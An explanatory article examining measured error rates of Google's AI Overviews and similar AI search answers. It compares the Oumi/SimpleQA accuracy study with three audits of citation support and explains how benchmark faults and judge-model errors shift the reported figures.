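# How often AI search answers are wrong, and whether more capable models make more errors

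## What an AI search summary is and what counts as an error in it

An AI search summary is a short text that a language model writes in reply to a search query and that the search engine places above its list of links. Google's version is the AI Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, call it arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI. Google reported more than 2 billion monthly users in July 2025, and the number has grown since. Estimates of the error rate of AI search summaries range from a few percent to more than half, in large part because studies differ on what counts as an error.

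A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word, or piece of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers whenever the prediction is off. Those numbers come to hold a great deal of factual knowledge. To answer a question, the model produces one piece at a time, each drawn from those that training has made likely at that point. This process doesn't include looking facts up, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Search products try to fix this with retrieval. Software fetches web pages on the question and gives their text to the model, which then writes from the pages as well as from memory. An AI search answer is any answer that a model writes this way, whether it appears on a search page or in a chatbot.

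Retrieval does not remove the errors. Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon found one that recommended mixing "1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce (Fortune, 2024). Google acknowledged "odd and erroneous overviews" in its post *AI Overviews*, but said that a very large number of the circulating screenshots were fake.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for overviews that falsely tied two publishers to subscription scams (LG München I, 2026). German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, liable only after someone had notified them of a clear infringement (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The Munich court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement. It rejected Google's argument that readers could check the links, because the overview reads as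 a complete answer and gives them no reason to. The order is an interim injunction, and Google has said it will appeal (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026).

### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google's systems first decide whether to show an overview. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, says that one appears only where the systems judge it "additive to classic Search", and that often none appears. In other statements collected by Xu and colleagues, Google says that its systems must also have high confidence in the quality of the response, and that it holds overviews back on sensitive, explicit, fast-changing or dangerous topics. Google does not publish the thresholds.

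Retrieval comes next and uses the same index and ranking systems as ordinary search. The model may also send out several related searches of its own, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In a newer guide, Google says that if someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover the best weedkillers for grass, how to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to stop them from coming back. In the study by Xu and colleagues, almost 30% of the sites that overviews cited were not on the first page of results for the same query, and fan-out is a plausible reason.

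A version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, adapted for the purpose then writes the text. It works alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The overview typically has about eight links. In the German version that the Munich judges examined, a link symbol follows individual passages, and clicking it opens a box of web pages that may be relevant to that passage. Google says its models identify further supporting pages while they generate the response, so a link doesn't show that the model took the sentence from that page.

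AI Mode is a separate part of Google Search that gives users a longer AI-written answer, instead of a summary above a results page, and lets them explore or compare at length. According to the guide, AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so an error rate for one cannot be assumed to apply to the other. People choose to open a chatbot with web search, such as ChatGPT, whereas an AI Overview appears to people who came for a list of links. A chatbot can also answer from memory without searching.

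The models behind these products change quickly. On 12 November 2026, Google announced in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) that it was bringing that model to Search worldwide. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that the model is now the default in AI Mode for all users and that Google also uses it for the hardest AI Overview questions. The wording implies that another model still writes the easier overviews. Paying subscribers can select a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in AI Mode, and *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that the page header no longer shows which model is in use. An auditor who collects a few thousand overviews may therefore be grading more than one model without knowing which wrote each overview, and Google may have replaced those models by the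 time the results appear.

How often Google shows an overview depends heavily on the query. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, all taken from its public lists of trending searches in the United States, and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Queries that began with "how" produced an overview 84% of the time, and those that began with "who" did so 48% of the time. The share also varied by subject, from 46% for hobbies and leisure to 27% for health and 7.5% for politics.

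The 13.7% figure is a poor guide to how often people see an overview in ordinary searching. Half of the sampled queries were about sport, because sport trends often, and fewer than one in twelve was a question. People who type full questions into Google will see an overview more than half the time. Those asking for an explanation are therefore the most exposed, and they are probably less able to spot a mistake than someone looking up a score.

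### Kinds of error

The simplest error is an answer that does not match the known correct one. For example, a summary might say that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, which is when construction began, rather than in 1889. To find such errors, a researcher needs questions with settled answers to grade against. Many real searches, such as "is this publisher reputable?", have no such answer.

Other errors are mismatches between the summary and the pages it cites. To find them, researchers usually split the summary into single factual statements, called claims, and compare each with the cited pages. A claim is supported if those pages state or imply it. Xu and colleagues give an example of an unsupported claim from an overview, which stated that tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site, although no cited page mentioned AXS. The claim may well be true, but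 a reader could not have confirmed it by following the links.

A worse case is a claim that its own source contradicts. One overview in the same sample described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. Other cases are borderline. One overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, but only one of two cited sources gave that year, and the other gave 2023. Xu and colleagues count such conflicts as failures. They are more lenient when a page supports a claim only loosely. For example, they passed an overview's claim that the 2026 Oscars would end at 10:30 p.m., although the cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony. Another research team could reasonably decide both cases the other way, which would change its error rate.

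Misattribution means crediting a statement to a source that did not make it, as when a summary presents a Reuters interview as the BBC's. In a more damaging example from the Munich case, the first source the overview listed for its accusations against the publishers was a law firm's warning about a different business, and LG München I found no reference to the publishers in it. An invented source is an article or web address that does not exist. A model answering from memory can produce a convincing title, author and date for a paper that nobody wrote. AI Overviews should be less prone to this, since Google accepts a page as a supporting link only if it is in the search index. They are more likely to link to a real page that does not support the sentence beside it.

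A harmful omission leaves out something the reader needs to know to stay safe. For example, a summary might give the correct maximum dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) but not mention that many cold remedies contain the same drug. Every sentence in it is true and may have a good source, yet a reader with a cold could take a double dose. Checking the summary's claims one by one will never catch this error, because the missing warning isn't among them. The audit by Xu and colleagues uses the label "omitted" in nearly the opposite sense, for a claim that appears in the overview but not in the pages it cites.

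### True, supported, both or neither

Whether a claim is correct and whether the cited pages support it are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur.

| | Cited pages support the claim | Cited pages do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, and a cited page reports it | A live temperature from Google's weather feed, where the text of the linked forecast page shows a different figure |
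| Incorrect | "Eating the right rocks can be good for you", from a satirical article | Two Munich publishers run subscription scams, though no linked page connects them with any |

The rock-eating answer dates from the first weeks after the 2024 launch, and Fortune traced it to what was apparently a piece in the *Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* includes an explanation from Liz Reid, the head of Google Search. She wrote that hardly anyone had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and almost no serious page dealt with the question. The satire, which another site had republished, filled this "data void". The model summarized the page accurately, so an audit that only compares summaries with their sources would pass this overview. The same thing can happen with a page that is out of date.

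A model can also write something true from memory and attach links that do not contain it. Xu and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch in overviews on the weather, which took their figures from Google's own data feed while the linked pages kept updating. By the time the researchers' software had saved those pages, the numbers no longer matched, so claims that were probably accurate failed the check. Whether such a mismatch counts as an error depends on what the links are for. It matters to readers who need to verify the fact or quote a source for it, but not to those who only want the fact.

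When a claim is both false and unsupported, the model has often combined facts about two different parties. LG München I found that the overview had linked the publishers to unrelated dubious firms, a connection that none of the pages made. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a similar case from AI Mode. A search for a German doctor's name and the word for suspension from work returned text about his suspension, criminal conviction and labour court lawsuits, all of which actually concerned another former professor. A court in Aachen barred the text after Google declined the doctor's request to remove it.

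Because correctness and support are separate properties, a researcher cannot calculate the rate of one from the rate of the other. Even knowing both rates is not enough to tell how many claims are both correct and supported. If 90 of 100 claims are correct and 90 are supported, the number that are both could be anywhere from 80, if different claims fail each test, to 90, if the same ten fail both.

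Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer matters as much. The overviews that Xu and colleagues sampled contained about 13 claims on average. If one claim in twenty were bad, and bad claims fell at random, about half of all 13-claim overviews would contain at least one (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49). In practice, bad claims tend to cluster in the same answers, which lowers the share. Still, a newspaper could report either "5% of claims" or "nearly half of answers" as the error rate for the same set of overviews.

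The word "hallucination" refers to different errors in different places. Google uses it for making things up, and says that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" (an LLM is a large language model). Xu and colleagues, who quote that statement, tested it by counting claims that the cited pages do not support, which include accurate temperatures as well as inventions. Tests of models answering from memory have no cited pages, so there the word means a wrong answer. One of these tests, AA-Omniscience, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a model can lower its hallucination score by declining to answer. The advice about eating rocks would be wrong by any answer key, but it would pass a check against its source, and it was not a hallucination in Google's sense.

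## Wrong answers: the test that found AI Overviews 91% correct

The most widely quoted error rate for AI Overviews measures how often their answers are wrong. It comes from a study by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. The *New York Times* commissioned the study and reported it in April 2026, in an article the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi found that overviews answered 85% of its test questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions during the first round and had upgraded to Gemini 3 by the second.

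### How Oumi ran the test

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi collected the overviews. Oumi took its queries from SimpleQA, a benchmark (a standard test set) of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published with their answers in 2024. Oumi's software opened a browser, searched Google for each question, and clicked the button that expands the overview. It took a screenshot, which another program converted to text, and saved the passages the overview cited. When Google showed no overview, or a cited page would not load, the software waited a minute and tried again, up to several times.

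OpenAI's GPT-5 then served as a judge model (a model that grades another system's answers) and compared each overview with the answer key. Oumi used a second judge model, its own HallOumi++, to check whether the cited pages supported each overview's claims. The overviews did much worse on this check.

News reports say that Oumi analysed 4,326 searches, which is the number of questions in SimpleQA. Webb's breakdown covers only the 1,609 that passed a filter Oumi needed for its check on sources. Most links in an overview point to a particular passage in a web page. Oumi kept an overview only if all its links were of this kind and the software could find every passage, so that the judge would see the text Google was citing. Of the 1,609 overviews that passed, 1,472 (91.5%) had the right answer and 137 did not. Webb gives no separate result for the other 2,717 questions.

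With 1,609 overviews, the 95% margin of sampling error on a score of 91% is 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,609), or about ±1.4 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. The sample was also limited to questions for which Google chose to show an overview and the links were easy to process. Since Google holds back overviews that its systems are unsure of, the excluded questions may well be harder than average. The 9% error rate is therefore a share of the overviews Oumi could assess, not of all the questions it asked. According to the *Times* article, Google can also return a right answer and then a wrong one to the same query seconds later.

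Oumi graded only the answer to the question. Search Engine Land reports that when asked how old the baseball pitcher Dick Drago was when he died, an overview gave the right age but the wrong date of death, which counts as correct. Webb counts 4,876 claims in the 1,609 overviews, or about three in each, so nobody checked the truth of roughly two-thirds of the claims. The share of overviews with no false statements could be well below 91%.

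The wrong answers that the *Times* describes had different causes. In one case, Google retrieved poor sources. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it answered 1987, although a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986. Of the three pages it linked, a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article gave both years. In another case, Google found the right page, a list of members of the Classical Music Hall of Fame that includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but the overview said there was no record of his induction.

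### How OpenAI wrote the questions

OpenAI built SimpleQA to test how accurately models answer factual questions from memory. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that long answers can contain dozens of claims, which makes grading slow and contentious, so they allowed only questions with one short, indisputable answer. The question writers OpenAI hired could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask for either the city or the company. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023 and stay the same over time. One typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

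The writers also had to make the questions difficult. For each one, they looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two people disagreed or their sources did not include at least two different websites.

These rules produce questions that are hard to answer from memory but often easy to look up. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, got 38% of them right without searching. In March 2025, OpenAI reported in *New tools for building agents* that a version of GPT-4o with web search got 90%. The questions were pre-screened to trip up models, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* objects, but the models in that screening were answering without the internet. Every question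 started from a web page that contained the answer, and a search engine has a good chance of finding that page or one like it.

The answer key has mistakes. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to a third person, and their judge model marked 56 of that person's answers wrong. They checked the 56 by hand and found that the judge had misgraded 15 and the person had made mistakes on 13, for example by giving only a year when the question asked for a month and year. The other 28 were problems with the questions. Some were ambiguous, some had reputable sources that disagreed, and some had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. The true figure is probably higher, since this check misses a mistake in the key if the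 third person relied on the same mistaken page.

Researchers at Google later produced a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, which Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe in *SimpleQA Verified*. Most of the 3,326 questions they removed were not known to be wrong. Many were near-duplicates (119 questions in the original asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), and others relied on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. They cut more to balance the topics and types of answer. They then looked for conflicts between sources and dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions as ambiguous or irreconcilable. They also corrected some other answers and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the new version accepts 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, which the original marked wrong because its answer key had 8,282.

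The 145 are 12% of the questions checked at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate. The share of bad questions is probably lower in the full set. Whenever Haas and colleagues had to choose which questions to keep, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. A question with a wrong answer in the key is very likely to meet that condition, so the procedure tends to select bad questions.

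### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the *Times* that the study "has serious holes". He said the benchmark contains incorrect information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". In a later statement quoted by Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Google also complained that Oumi had used one AI to grade another.

The complaint about the answer key is partly fair, because a few bad questions can make up a much larger share of the errors when a system scores 91% than when it scores 38%. Suppose about 45 of Oumi's 1,609 questions (2.8%) were faulty and Google was marked wrong on all of them. Removing them would leave 92 wrong overviews out of 1,564, and the error rate would drop from 8.5% to about 6%. It would drop further if more questions were faulty. But an overview and the answer key can share the same error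 if both come from the same web page, and Oumi would have marked such an overview correct.

Cleaning the answer key raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than four points, but Oumi's comparison of the original and cleaned tests doesn't show this. Oumi argues that the original's faults can't matter much because Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other. Haas and colleagues report 55.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original and 55.6 on the cleaned version. (The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted ones answered correctly. This model attempted nearly everything, so its score is almost the same as percent correct.) The two scores are close partly because the researchers deliberately removed easy questions. The model's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they removed conflicts, corrected answers and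 added ranges for numbers. They then noted that the test had become easier and threw out 73 questions that leading models all got right, which brought the score back down to 55.6.

AI Overviews wouldn't necessarily gain four points as well. The model was answering from memory, and it had far more wrong answers that a better key could turn into right ones. Haas and colleagues say that models with search tools get nearly everything right on the cleaned version, though they give no figures. If overviews did too, much of the 9% marked wrong would be due to errors in the answer key. Oumi could check this fairly easily by regrading the overviews it already has for questions that appear in both its set of 1,609 and the cleaned set of 1,000.

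Google's objection to the use of a judge model is weaker. Deciding whether a paragraph contains "Michio Sugeno" is much easier than answering the question, and Google's own researchers used an OpenAI model as the judge for SimpleQA Verified. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers to SimpleQA questions and disagreed with their judge on two. Haas and colleagues did find that long answers and approximate numbers cause grading problems, and overviews are longer than the answers most models give to such questions. Oumi says it checked a small sample of its judges' decisions by hand. Webb reports the result for HallOumi but not for the correctness judge, which the post calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. The judge may have misgraded a few of the 137 answers it marked wrong and a few of the 1,472 it marked right.

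The most serious of the three objections is that the questions are unrepresentative, and Oumi's reply does not address it. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid". Few people ask Google when a Colombian municipality was founded. However, Google's preferred test is a subset of the same questions, so switching to it would not help. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another set of questions, which Google built to reflect what many users are interested in, but Google's researchers then kept only those that were difficult for models. Much the same selection makes SimpleQA unlike ordinary searching.

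This could bias the result in either direction. Everyday questions are mostly about better-known things than SimpleQA's, which should make them easier. But many have answers that change or that depend on what the person meant, and OpenAI deliberately left such questions out of SimpleQA. The *Times* describes a man in Toronto who saw a news story about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when it had happened. In its overview, Google answered that there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death, directly above a newspaper article about it. SimpleQA could not have caught this error, because it has no questions about recent news. The error rate on real searches might be 2% or 20%, and a SimpleQA score gives little help in telling which.

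Google has the search logs that would settle the matter. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, complained to Ortiz that Google has not published comprehensive accuracy data that outsiders have verified.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The *Times* combined the error rate with the number of Google searches and reported that Google "provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The number of searches comes from a Google post about shopping, Srinivasan's *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (2025). According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025), the post gives the number as "more than 5 trillion" a year and cites internal data from January 2025.

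The calculation needs three numbers:

wrong overviews = searches × share of searches with an overview × share of those overviews that are wrong

If 9% of 5 trillion searches a year gave wrong answers, that would be 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. But this assumes that every search produces an overview, and most probably don't. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half do. The only measured share discussed so far is the 13.7% Xu and colleagues found for trending queries.

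| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong overviews per year | Wrong overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 62 billion | 7 million |

So the estimate reaches "tens of millions" if overviews appear on half of all searches, but not if they appear on 13.7%. Even the figure of 7 million an hour comes from multiplying an error rate for obscure trivia questions by a display rate for trending topics, so it isn't a measurement of errors on real searches. Nobody has measured how often the overviews on those trending queries give wrong answers. The total would be about 1.6 million an hour if 2% of them did, and nearly 16 million if 20% did.

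Many searches are not questions. Someone who types the name of a bank wants its website, and a mistake in an overview on that search, if one appears, may do no harm. A usable estimate of the total number of errors would need a random sample of real searches, weighted by how often people make them, with a person checking each overview that appeared. The total would still be large, because Google handles so many searches that even a very low error rate produces a lot of errors. A large total is therefore not evidence that overviews are unreliable, and someone deciding whether to trust one needs to know the error rate.

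### What to compare the 91% with

The Decoder's article points out that the study doesn't address whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. Web pages are often wrong too, and people misread them, so the 9% error rate could be better or worse than that of ordinary search.

The closest thing to a measured human baseline comes from OpenAI's quality check, in which a third person answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, citing sources. This person scored 94.4% according to the judge model, about three points above the overviews. If we correct the judge's 15 mistakes and leave out the 28 faulty questions, the score rises to 959 of 972, or 98.7%. The comparison favours the human in one respect, because OpenAI had already discarded every question on which its first two people disagreed. This person was also paid to get the answers right, and most people searching on a phone will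 put in less effort. Still, the result suggests that careful searching is more accurate than the overviews on these questions, though it takes much longer.

People in experiments have scored lower than AI Overviews. In *Seek and You Shall Find* (2026), participants who used a plain page of links completed 73.2% of their search tasks correctly and looked at only 1.3 results on average. Their tasks differed from SimpleQA's, so these results don't show that overviews beat people by 18 points. An older study, *Comparing Google to Ask-a-Librarian Service for Answering Factual and Topical Questions*, checked Google's top ten results for answers to 100 factual questions that people had sent to public librarians, and found answers to only 29. Search engines have improved since then, but a list of links can fail too, usually because it doesn't contain the answer.

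Before AI Overviews, Google often put a featured snippet, a box with a passage from a single website, at the top of the page. In a 2018 post, Google cited a test by the firm Stone Temple that found snippets and similar boxes 97.4% accurate. That is higher than the 91% for AI Overviews, but the test, Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2017* (2017), used 5,000 questions about everyday facts and avoided trick questions. Google directly answered 74.3% of them, and 97.4% of those answers were fully correct and complete. This means that about 72% of all the questions got a complete and correct answer in a box, while roughly a quarter got only ordinary results.

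Snippets were therefore more reliable partly because Google used them more selectively, on easier questions. Whether they would be more accurate than overviews on the same questions is unknown. If overviews now answer many questions for which Google would once have shown only links, they could give more people the right answer than snippets did, despite a higher error rate, but they would also give more people a wrong answer.

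How much this matters depends on what people do with a wrong answer. In an experiment in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered yes-or-no health questions using ordinary links, an AI overview or a chat assistant. Those who saw an overview with an incorrect answer were less likely to be right afterwards. A fair test of AI Overviews would give people the same everyday questions with and without the overview, and count both the people it misled and those it helped who would otherwise have had a wrong answer or none.

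## Claims the cited pages do not support, and why three audits disagree

Besides grading the answers, Oumi checked whether the cited pages supported each claim in an overview, and found that about a third of the claims were unsupported. Two academic teams ran the same kind of check in 2026, and one found 11% of claims unsupported while the other found 53%. All three teams collected their overviews between February and September 2026. Google may have changed the product in that time, but most of the gap seems to come from how the teams checked the claims.

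### What each audit found

Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split 7,491 overviews on trending searches into 98,020 claims. The model then compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| A cited page supports it only loosely | 4,271 | 4.4% |
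| No cited page mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The last three rows show the unsupported claims, which total 10,816, or 11.0%. Most are claims that no cited page mentions, and many of those may be true. The contradicted claims are more worrying because either the overview or its source must be wrong, and someone who reads only the overview cannot see the conflict.

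For SimpleQA's trivia questions, Webb reports that 67% of the 4,876 claims in Oumi's 1,609 overviews had support.

The highest rate comes from health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench in September 2026. HealthBench is a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI models. They divided the resulting overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point, but could score only 12,175. Of the rest, 4,996 were factual statements with no link, 4,271 were headings or conversational filler, and 2,618 cited a page that the software couldn't read. Their judge model found no support for 6,440 of the scored statements, or 52.9%. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, they estimated the unsupported share at about 43%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor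 after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

The three designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Trending searches | Trivia questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews collected | March–April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Unit | Single fact | Claim, roughly a sentence | Paragraph or bullet point |
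| Evidence that counts | Full text of every page the overview cites | Only the passages the links point to | Full text of the pages cited for that statement |
| If software can't read a page | Auditors ignore the page and keep the claim | Auditors drop the whole overview | Auditors drop the statement, unless another cited page supports it |
| Judge model | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi-8B-classifier |
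| Unsupported | 11.0% | 33% | 52.9% (43.3% corrected) |

### Why the rates differ

Health questions are harder than questions about a football match, and Agnoli and colleagues suggest that this is one reason their rate is so much higher than the 11%, though probably a small one. In Xu and colleagues' 74 overviews on health, 94.8% of the claims passed, the best result for any subject. Within the health audit, support fell only from 52.2% on the questions with the fewest grading criteria to 46.3% on those with the most. It was 49.9% for single questions of 44 words or fewer, which are the closest to ordinary searches. So the difficulty of the question changes the rate by only a few points, while the gap between the two audits is about 40. A web page is much more likely to cover exactly a trending health search than a worried parent's description of a child, however short. That could account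 for more of the gap than these comparisons suggest, but hardly for most of it.

Which text each audit accepts as evidence matters more. Suppose an overview gives a museum's opening year in one sentence and its ticket price in another, with a different page linked to each. If the opening year appears only on the page linked to the ticket price, Xu and colleagues would pass the claim because they accept support from any cited page. Agnoli and colleagues would fail it because that page is linked to the other sentence. If the year appears on the right page but two paragraphs below the linked passage, Agnoli and colleagues would pass it and Oumi would fail it.

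Few people will open all eight or so links in an overview to check one sentence, so the 11% is a low estimate of how often someone who clicks the nearest link will find the claim unsupported. Oumi's rule can overcount unsupported claims. It is fair to a reader who looks only at the highlighted passage, but Google doesn't disclose what text it gives the model, and Webb acknowledges that the model may draw on the rest of the page. A claim that failed Oumi's check may therefore still have come from the cited page.

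The rules also differ on how to count sentences without links. Xu and colleagues judged every claim against all the cited pages, whether or not it had a link of its own. Agnoli and colleagues excluded the 4,996 unlinked factual statements in their sample from the support rate. If they had counted those as unsupported, the rate would have been 33% (5,735 of 17,171 factual statements) before any correction.

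Accepting loose support explains less of the gap than one might expect. Xu and colleagues passed claims that the sources backed only in broader terms, but failing all of these would have raised their unsupported share only from 11.0% to 15.4%. Agnoli and colleagues were lenient in a different way, passing a whole paragraph if their judge passed at least half its factual sentences. Oumi's judge has labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", and Webb doesn't say which of them count as support. The choice could matter a good deal, because if a page gives the dates of an event as 23–25 April, most people would accept it as support for "a three-day event", but a judge that allows no inference would not.

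Pages that the software couldn't read affect the rates in different directions. Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of posts and videos on sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which made up about 14% of all the links. A claim that came from a YouTube video therefore counted as unsupported unless another cited page also contained it. They counted 5,658 contradicted or unmentioned claims in overviews that cited at least one such site. If all of them were in fact supported, the unsupported share would be (10,816 − 5,658) / 98,020, or 5.3%.

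Xu and colleagues present 5.3% as a floor, but its allowance for social media is very generous. To reach it, they excuse about 1,430 claims that a readable page contradicted. Even if a Facebook post supported one of these claims, the sources would conflict, and conflicts count as failures in the audit. Excusing only the claims that no readable page mentioned gives 6.7%.

The other known fault in this audit is the mismatch between live weather figures and the linked forecast pages, which is the main reason only 48.2% of claims in the climate category passed. Searches for school closings had the same problem. When Xu and colleagues removed the 12 affected overviews from the jobs and education category, support there rose from 76.9% to 87.7%. The effect on the overall rate is small, though. The climate category has 128 overviews, which would be roughly 1,700 claims at 13 each. If about half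 of those failed, they would contribute less than one of the 11 percentage points.

In the health audit, the treatment of unreadable pages raised the support rate. A statement with one readable and one unreadable source was counted as supported if the readable page backed it, but was dropped from the sample if that page didn't. All 2,618 statements dropped this way had therefore failed on the pages that could be read. If none of them was supported, the uncorrected support rate would be 38.8% instead of 47.1%, and if all of them were, it would be 56.5%. Oumi dropped whole overviews when it couldn't locate a linked passage, and there is no way to tell whether that raised or lowered its result.

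The remaining factor is the choice of judge model. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, measured how much this choice alone can change the rate of unsupported claims. They put questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and collected 11,943 claims for which it cited a YouTube video. Three judge models then graded the same claims against the videos' transcripts and descriptions, using identical instructions. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge.

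GPT-5.2 was the strictest judge, mainly because it failed more claims for overstating the video's content. Grok 4.1 Fast, from the same family as the judge Xu and colleagues used, was fairly lenient. Of 203 claims that people also graded, Grok passed 21 that they considered unsupported and failed 9 that they considered supported. Xu and colleagues' judge had different instructions and checked text instead of video, so its errors won't be the same. Still, changing only the judge produced a fivefold range, about as large as the gap between the lowest and highest of the three audits.

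### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge model errs, they can correct for it. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly supported statements that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly unsupported ones that it fails. The share the judge passes overall is then a mixture of correct passes and mistaken ones:

observed support = true support × sensitivity + (1 − true support) × (1 − specificity)

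Solving for the true support gives

true support = (observed support + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models because the raw score is biased in a direction that depends on the true rate. The raw score is too low when nearly every claim is supported, because most of the judge's mistakes are then supported claims marked as unsupported, and too high when almost no claims are supported.

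To estimate the two numbers, Agnoli and colleagues had two people check 100 statements against their cited pages. The coders found 67 supported and 33 unsupported. The judge passed 51 of the 67 (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and failed 30 of the 33 (a specificity of 90.9%). It was therefore too strict on balance, and the correction raises the observed support of 47.1%:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%

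The 95% confidence interval for the supported share runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, so the unsupported share could be anywhere from 31% to 55%. Before the correction, the interval for support was 46.1% to 48.2%, but it was that narrow only because it left out the judge's mistakes. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 hand-coded statements, so hand-coding a few hundred more would narrow the interval far more than collecting ten times as many overviews.

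The correction is less reliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A judge that is right about 60% of supported statements and 60% of unsupported ones gives a denominator of only 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

The corrected 56.7% is also ten points below the coders' own result, which was 67 of 100 statements supported. The coders probably had a slightly easier batch, since the judge passed 54% of the hand-coded statements but only 47.1% of the full set. That difference could easily arise by chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that starts from the coders' result and adjusts it by part of this difference. With the weight that minimises the variance, about 0.6 for these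 numbers, it gives 67 − 0.6 × (54 − 47.1), or about 63%. Lee and colleagues prefer the 1978 formula because it stays unbiased even when the hand-coded sample isn't typical of the rest. The best estimate of the unsupported share is therefore 37% or 43%, depending on the method. Both estimates assume the coders were right, and because the two people coded different statements, we can't tell how often they would have disagreed.

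By the same arithmetic, the judge's errors could account for much of the gap between audits. If 89% of the claims in a set of overviews are supported, as Xu and colleagues found, a judge with the error rates from the health audit would mark 0.89 × 0.761 + 0.11 × 0.091, or 69%, as supported and the other 31% as unsupported. That is almost exactly Oumi's result for trivia questions.

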